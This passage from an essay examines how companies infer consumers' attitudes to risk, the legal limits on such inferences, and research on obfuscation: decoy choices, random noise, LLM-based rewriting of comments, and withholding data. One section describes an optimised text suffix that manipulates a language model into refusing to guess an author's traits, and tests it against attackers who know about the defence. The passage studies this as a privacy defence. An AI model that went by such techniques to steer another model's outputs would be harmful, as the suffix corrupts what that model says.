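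Discounts are also hard to regulate. PBS reported that the National Retail Federation responded to the FTC's draft policy by saying that shops want to keep offering rewards and incentives, and New York City's ban exempts genuine, transparent discounts. But a shop can reach the same prices with a surcharge or a discount. It can charge $50 for a warranty and add $20 for cautious customers, or charge $70 and send everyone else a $20 coupon. The pharmacy in the FTC staff's example personalises its prices only by choosing who gets the offer. Regulators will have to judge which discounts are genuine, and a coupon sent only to people who score low for caution probably should not count as genuine.

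California's privacy law applies to the inferences themselves, counting them as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, predispositions or attitudes. The state's attorney general advised in 2022 that consumers can generally ask to see such inferences, even if the company produced them itself. A Californian could therefore ask a shop whether it has scored her attitude to risk. In 2026 the governor vetoed AB 1542, which would have banned companies from selling or sharing sensitive personal information (Frankfurt Kurnit, *California Legislation*, 2026). Like the GDPR's strictest rules, the bill protected listed categories of data, so it would probably have done little for an inferred attitude to risk.

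The FTC's draft policy would use the agency's existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. Under the draft, a company that personalises prices where consumers expect everyone to see the same price should disclose that it does so, on what basis, and with what types of data. A company could comply by telling a customer that her price reflects her willingness to pay, estimated from her earlier purchases with the same account, but not by calling the price "specially selected". Even from the fuller notice, she would not learn that the shop had classified her as cautious.

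The law firm Willkie (2026) lists some of the draft's examples of prices that would cause concern. A food delivery company charges a customer more because its data suggest she cannot easily leave home, a hotel raises its rate for someone travelling to a funeral, and a ride-hailing company charges a passenger more when she has no rival's app on her phone. These companies exploit a customer's needs or limited alternatives. None of them has inferred how she weighs one kind of mistake against another, but the disclosure duty would apply equally if they had.

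The draft treats insurance and credit differently because their prices have to vary with the risk of covering or lending to each person. New York's disclosure law also exempts insurers. The need to price by risk justifies charging customers according to their chance of a claim, but not according to how much they fear one. A cautious customer and a bold one with the same car and driving record cost the insurer the same amount.

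From 2014, insurance regulators in Maryland, California and several other states told insurers to stop price optimisation, which meant setting premiums partly by how large an increase a customer would accept before leaving. California's definition covers any method that takes account of some customers' greater willingness to pay, so it would cover charging cautious customers more for their caution. An insurer could still break the rule without labelling anyone as cautious, if its model raised prices for people who insure their windscreens because they tend to accept higher quotes. A regulator would have to compare premiums with expected claims to notice.

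## Tests of ways to hide one's values

The law only partly protects information inferred about a person's attitude to risk, so some people may want to make the inference harder. Obfuscation means choosing or altering records so that an observer learns less about one's values. A person can make a different choice, add errors to the record of a choice, rewrite what she says, or withhold part of the record. Researchers have tested versions of all four methods, but not on people's own decisions about insurance, savings or sick days.

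### Choosing the option that reveals least

Chorus, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2020), in *Obfuscation maximization-based decision-making*, distinguish hiding from deceiving. A deceiver wants an onlooker to reach a wrong conclusion about his motives, while a hider wants her to say that she doesn't know. They measure how well someone hides by the entropy of the onlooker's beliefs after she has seen his choice:

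H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability she gives to each possible set of preferences. Entropy is zero when she is certain and highest when she considers every set equally likely.

In their example, a politician votes on three plans for tourism in an area of great natural beauty. One plan brings large economic benefits but does nothing for nature, another does the reverse, and a compromise scores half as well on both. Onlookers assume that he gives each goal a weight of 0, 1 or 2, and at first consider all nine combinations equally likely. Applying the formulas of Chorus and colleagues gives these beliefs:

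| | Before the vote | After a vote for the economic plan | After a vote for the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| He cares more about the economy | 33% | 70% | 22% |
| He cares about both equally | 33% | 28% | 56% |
| He cares more about nature | 33% | 2% | 22% |
| Entropy | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

Choosing the compromise reveals the least about his values, though it still suggests that he has balanced views. If he does, he loses nothing by choosing it. If he instead gives the economy a weight of 2 and nature a weight of 1, he loses 1.5, because the economic plan is worth 6 to him and the compromise only 4.5.

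Chorus and colleagues had 62 students play a game in pairs to test whether people can find the option that hides the most. Both players saw a grid showing which of five actions each of five rules allowed. One player secretly received a rule and chose one of the three actions it allowed. The other player, the onlooker, then either guessed the rule, earning €10 if she was right and nothing if she was wrong, or declined to guess and took €5. The first player earned €10 only if she declined, so he gained nothing by misleading her into a wrong guess.

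The students chose the action with the highest entropy 59% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the most revealing action 9% of the time. Onlookers guessed in 17% of rounds and were right in 37% of those, so on average a guess earned them less than the €5 they gave up. Most students probably did not calculate anything. In 90% of rounds, they chose the action that the most rules allowed, or one tied for the most, which is a simple way to keep several explanations open.

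This result shows that people can hide a motive when someone pays them to, but the conditions made hiding easier. The students were taking a course on analysing choices, and the motive they hid was a rule given to them on a card rather than a conviction. They also gave up nothing by hiding it, because all the actions the rule allowed were equally good.

### When people care what their choices reveal

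If people regularly avoid choices that would reveal their values, an observer can no longer assume that any choice shows what a person prefers. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) gives the example of Alice, who most wants to read a certain political blog but knows that someone is recording what she reads. She may choose another blog because she would rather have the observer think she prefers that one.

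They assume that Alice has a fixed ranking of the blogs and, other things being equal, prefers to reveal less. They prove that any set of choices is still compatible with any ranking. An observer who allows for every possible concern about privacy can therefore learn nothing about her tastes, even by designing the menus she chooses from.

An observer can infer more under a more specific assumption. Suppose each blog has a value to Alice, and she subtracts a fixed penalty for each comparison her choice reveals. A party blog is worth 10 to her, a news blog 8 and a sports blog 7. The penalty is 1 for revealing that she prefers the party blog to the news blog, 2 for revealing that she prefers it to the sports blog, and 0 for any other comparison. If only the party and news blogs are available, she chooses the party blog, because 10 − 1 is more than 8. If the sports blog is also available, the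 party blog is worth only 10 − 1 − 2, or 7, so she chooses the news blog. An observer who ignored privacy would find her inconsistent, like the dinner guest with the apples.

Cummings and colleagues prove that some patterns of choice do not fit this additive model, so researchers can test it against data. But the full test takes so long that they suggest checking a simpler condition, which all additive choosers meet but other people might meet too.

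Their main result resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any behaviour fits any goal. It shows what an observer cannot rule out, but it doesn't measure how often people disguise their tastes. Few people mind who sees them carrying an umbrella, so an observer who assumes they don't mind will usually be right. Alice also has to read a blog she likes less to get her privacy, so her protection is limited by how willing she is to go without what she wants.

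### Acting slightly below one's best

Engineers have studied whether a "cognitive" radar, which adjusts its signals to get the best results within its limits, can hide its goal by giving up a little performance. An opponent can probe the radar, record its responses and work out its goal, then use this knowledge to jam it.

The opponent relies on Afriat's theorem, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) explains with a shopper on a fixed budget. Suppose she buys one basket of goods when a second would have cost less, and later buys the second when the first would have cost less. No stable set of tastes explains both purchases. If her record contains no such contradiction, including across longer chains of purchases, some set of tastes does explain it, and the theorem shows how to construct those that fit. Many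 sets always fit, so the observer ends up with a range of possible goals.

In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry have the radar change its responses just enough that its true goal barely passes this test. An opponent who prefers goals that pass comfortably will then favour other goals. In simulations, deliberately giving up a little performance largely hid the radar's strategy. Their *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a more general version that hides the decision maker's limits instead of its goal. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the tradeoff between concealment and performance. At 0 the decision maker acts normally, and at 1 its true limits fail the opponent's test outright, but it loses the most performance.

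*What Do Our Choices Say About Our Preferences?* (2020) describes a similar way to adjust how much someone reveals when she must accept or reject candidates one at a time. At one extreme she follows the best known strategy, and at the other she picks at random and reveals nothing. *How to Protect Your Privacy?* (2020) describes how a decision maker can also hide beliefs, by taking slightly worse actions so that the beliefs an observer reconstructs do not include the real one.

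The office worker with a cough could use the same idea and lose little by it. Suppose her c is 0.3 and her risks of being infectious are evenly spread between 0 and 1. She could draw a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 once, keep it secret, and add it to her switching point from then on. On the scale where the losses from her two mistakes add up to one, this would add an average loss of about 0.0017 per decision. Staying home every time she had a symptom would add 0.045, about 27 times as much.

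An observer with unlimited records would eventually find her switching point, say 25%, but could conclude only that her c lies between 0.15 and 0.35. Hiding her values this way leaves her only slightly worse off, because mistakes close to the switching point do little harm. But a company can still predict when she will stay home as accurately as before, because the trick hides only her values.

### Adding errors to the record

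A person can also choose as she likes and have software add random errors to the record of her choices. The idea comes from randomised response, a survey method that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. A random device that only the respondent sees determines whether she gives the true answer to an embarrassing question or its opposite, so nobody else can be sure whether any one answer is true.

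Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives a way to measure this protection. The version for single records limits how much more likely any entry can be under one true answer than under another. The ratio of these two probabilities can be at most e raised to the power of a privacy parameter, so a smaller parameter means more privacy.

Suppose the office worker's phone logs whether she stayed home each time she woke up with symptoms, and flips a random quarter of the entries before sending them to an app company. The company sees "home" with 75% probability if she stayed home and 25% probability if she went to work. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the privacy parameter is ln 3, or about 1.1 per record.

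Without flipping, the share of "home" entries jumps from 0% to 100% at her switching point. With flipping, it jumps only from 25% to 75%. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so finding a jump half as large takes roughly four times as many. The exact multiple depends on how sure the company wants to be, but the rule gives a sense of the tradeoff:

| Share of entries flipped | Privacy parameter per record | Jump at her switching point | Records needed, compared with no flipping |
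|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 80 points | About 1.6 times |
| 25% | 1.1 | 50 points | About 4 times |
| 40% | 0.4 | 20 points | About 25 times |
| 50% | 0 | None | No number is enough |

The company would now need around 300 records, instead of the 74 accurate ones in the earlier calculation. At ten mornings with symptoms a year, collecting them would take thirty years. Noise would delay a supermarket much less, because it sees her make several purchases a week. Noise only slows the inference unless the phone flips half the entries, which makes the record worthless.

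Privacy loss also adds up across records, so protection that looks strong for each record can be weak over a year. Suppose a company initially thinks she is equally likely to stay home or go to work when her risk is 35%. One entry can raise either probability to at most 75%. If she faces the same risk ten times and seven of the entries read "home", the odds that she stays home become 81 to 1. The guarantee for all ten records together has a parameter of about 11, which would allow odds of nearly 60,000 to 1.

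The errors do little harm to statistics about large groups. If 40% of an app's users really stayed home, about 45% of the flipped entries would read "home", since a quarter of the entries would read "home" even if everyone had gone to work. An analyst who knows the flipping rate can subtract 25 points and double the result to recover the 40%. The errors are a bigger problem for services that need to know about one person. An assistant that learned the worker's habits from flipped entries would need the same thirty years to advise her well.

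The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If her phone adds it, the company never has the true record. If the company collects true records and adds noise only to the statistics it publishes, the noise protects her from outsiders but not from the company. Training a model with differential privacy protects only the people in the training data. A shop could train a model this way on other customers' data, then apply it to her accurate purchase history to guess her politics.

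### Rewriting what people say

Flipping a yes-or-no entry is simple, but people reveal much more in sentences. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that rewrites a comment before its author posts it. One language model identifies the words that contribute most to a guess about, say, the author's occupation. A second model makes the guess, explains it step by step, and rewrites the text so that those steps no longer lead to the guess. The software repeats this up to five times, or until the second model has little confidence in its guess.

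The researchers tried the software on invented comments and on real ones from Reddit, and measured how often other models still guessed a personal characteristic correctly:

| Guessing model | Comments | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Invented | 71% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Invented | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | Reddit | 79% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reddit | 73% | 33% |

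Most of the gain seems to come from using a model's guesses to guide the rewriting rather than from the new refinements. An earlier method that also did this reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on the invented comments to 26%.

The protection varied between characteristics. In a test with a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, accuracy fell from 74% to 7% for location, but only from 79% to 53% for gender and from 51% to 41% for income. A place name is easy to remove, but income has only a few possible levels and shows in many small remarks. The same is probably true of attitude to risk, which the researchers did not test.

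Rewriting a comment can also remove the details that made it worth posting. In one example, a man in Montreal recalls that as a teenager he loved watching James Bond films and imagining himself in Sean Connery's place. The rewritten comment describes "a person in a city" who enjoyed "famous movies." The model then guessed that the author was a woman, so the rewriting hid his gender, but it also left little for other Bond fans to reply to.

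Yan and colleagues also tried adding a short string of text to the end of the otherwise unchanged comment. Software finds the string by trial and error, keeping changes that make a model more likely to begin its answer with "I" and continue with a word such as "cannot." This cut the accuracy of one model, Llama 2 7B, from 54% to 2%. Guessing at random whenever the model refused would raise the figure to about 14%. The search needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, so they could run it only on models whose weights are public.

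People do worse without such tools. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short comments that each revealed one of eight characteristics, such as age or education. They recognised the characteristic 48% of the time, compared with 40% for guessing. The researchers then told the participants what a language model could infer and asked them to rewrite the text to prevent it, which they did successfully 28% of the time. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple instruction, succeeded 50% of the time, and a tool designed to remove personal details succeeded 24% of the time at best.

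Many participants changed the wrong words. For example, one comment said that an MBA had opened doors in the writer's career and personal life. One participant hid the writer's education by replacing "MBA" with "my degree", but another deleted the mention of a career and left "MBA" in place. Paraphrasing was the most common approach and the least effective. Making a detail more general or adding ambiguity worked better.

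In ordinary use, nobody tells people which inference to prevent, and they rarely see whether they succeeded. But they might take more care with their own secrets than with a stranger's comment. Hiding one's caution would be harder than the participants' task, because no single word like "MBA" reveals it.

### Hiding limits from the other side's agent

A person who delegates decisions to an AI agent has to keep the agent's actions, as well as her own writing, from revealing her values. The defences described earlier for personalised assistants either let much of the information leak or made the assistant less useful. Rani's simulated negotiations showed that bargaining offers more room for randomness.

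The random offset from the office worker's example could work here too. If a woman would pay up to $3,000 for health insurance, her software could pick a random limit between $2,700 and $3,000 and give the agent only that number. A seller who worked out the agent's exact limit would still not know hers. She would sometimes miss a $2,900 policy she would have bought, but she might also pay less when the seller accepts the lower limit as final.

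### Withholding data and controlling inferences

In 2017 Foster Provost and three colleagues studied "cloaking", in which a user tells a company not to use particular pieces of data for a particular inference. They calculated which of each user's Facebook Likes contributed most to a prediction about that user. Users usually needed to hide only a small share of their Likes to prevent the prediction, and wrong predictions were easier to prevent than correct ones.

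The effect of hiding data fades as people generate new data. In a later study, Provost, Sandra Matz and colleagues found that hiding whole groups of related data worked for longer than hiding single items, but did more damage to predictions the user wanted. For example, someone who hides every Like about religion to conceal her politics may stop hearing about concerts at her church.

People can use such controls only if they know what a company has inferred about them. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that infers things about a person from their ChatGPT history and links each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves, covering their identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals.

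The participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. The inferences that made them most uncomfortable were both intrusive and surprising. One woman had not expected the system to infer from her conversations that she might be socially isolated. Even among the 166 accurate inferences, participants considered 23 not worth the system having.

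Participants were much more comfortable with the AI platform using an inference (3.75 on average) than with advertisers (2.58) or outside services that might act on it (2.34). The distinction between platform and advertisers is hard to apply to ChatGPT, because OpenAI both runs the platform and chooses the advertisements. The participants used ChatGPT regularly and were willing to upload their histories, so other people may be less comfortable.

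Participants wanted to correct some inferences and restrict the use of others. One wished she could reply, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." Correcting an inference would help someone a system had mistaken for a gambler, but it would also give the company a more accurate profile. A person who wants to hide her attitude to risk might therefore do better to leave the mistake uncorrected. Restrictions on use avoid this problem if the company follows them, which she cannot easily check.

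### If the observer knows about the defence

Several of these methods work best against an observer who does not expect them. Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the radar's opponent does not know about the masking, and leave the case where both sides are informed to future work. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) assumes the same of an observer watching a system that hides its goal. An informed opponent could look for goals that barely pass the test instead of those that pass comfortably.

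Yan and colleagues tested informed attackers directly. Some deleted up to 64 characters from the end of each comment, in case it contained a protective string. Others asked GPT-4o to remove anything that looked out of place:

| Accuracy of guesses | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54% | 57% |
| Protective string | 2% | 0% |
| Protective string, attacker deletes the ending | 27% | 1% |
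| Protective string, attacker cleans the text with GPT-4o | 24% | 34% |

An attacker who cleans the text recovers about half of the lost accuracy, and a better cleaning method might recover the rest, since the original comment is still in the text. Rewriting the comment should protect better against this attack because it removes the information, though the researchers did not test the attack on rewritten comments.

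Provost and his colleagues also found that a company could make cloaking much harder with a simple change to its model. Even a company that respects a user's choice to hide data may learn something from the gap in her record. Suppose 12% of a shop's customers have diabetes, and half of them hide their medical purchases, compared with 5% of other customers. If the shop can see that a customer has hidden that category, the chance that she has diabetes rises to 58%. The gap would be about as informative as the sharps container in Berke and colleagues' data. To prevent this, the shop's system would have to make hidden purchases look as if they had never happened, or many healthy customers would have to hide theirs too.

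The students in the hiding game did well although their opponents knew the rules and the payments. They chose actions that fit several explanations, so their opponents could not work out which rule they had just from knowing that they wanted to hide it. Randomised response is safe for a similar reason. Even if the phone company publishes the flipping rate, nobody can tell which entries are false. The office worker can likewise announce that she uses an offset of up to 0.1, as long as she keeps her own number secret.

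These sturdier defences still have drawbacks. Flipping records makes the data less accurate, and much of that loss falls on the company that wanted accurate data, so it has little reason to offer this protection unless customers or regulators insist. A person who hides her values by choosing differently bears the loss herself, and for hedged decisions she may lose the protection she wanted. A woman who dreads a large bill could conceal her caution from her insurer by taking a high deductible, but she would then have to live with the risk of that bill.
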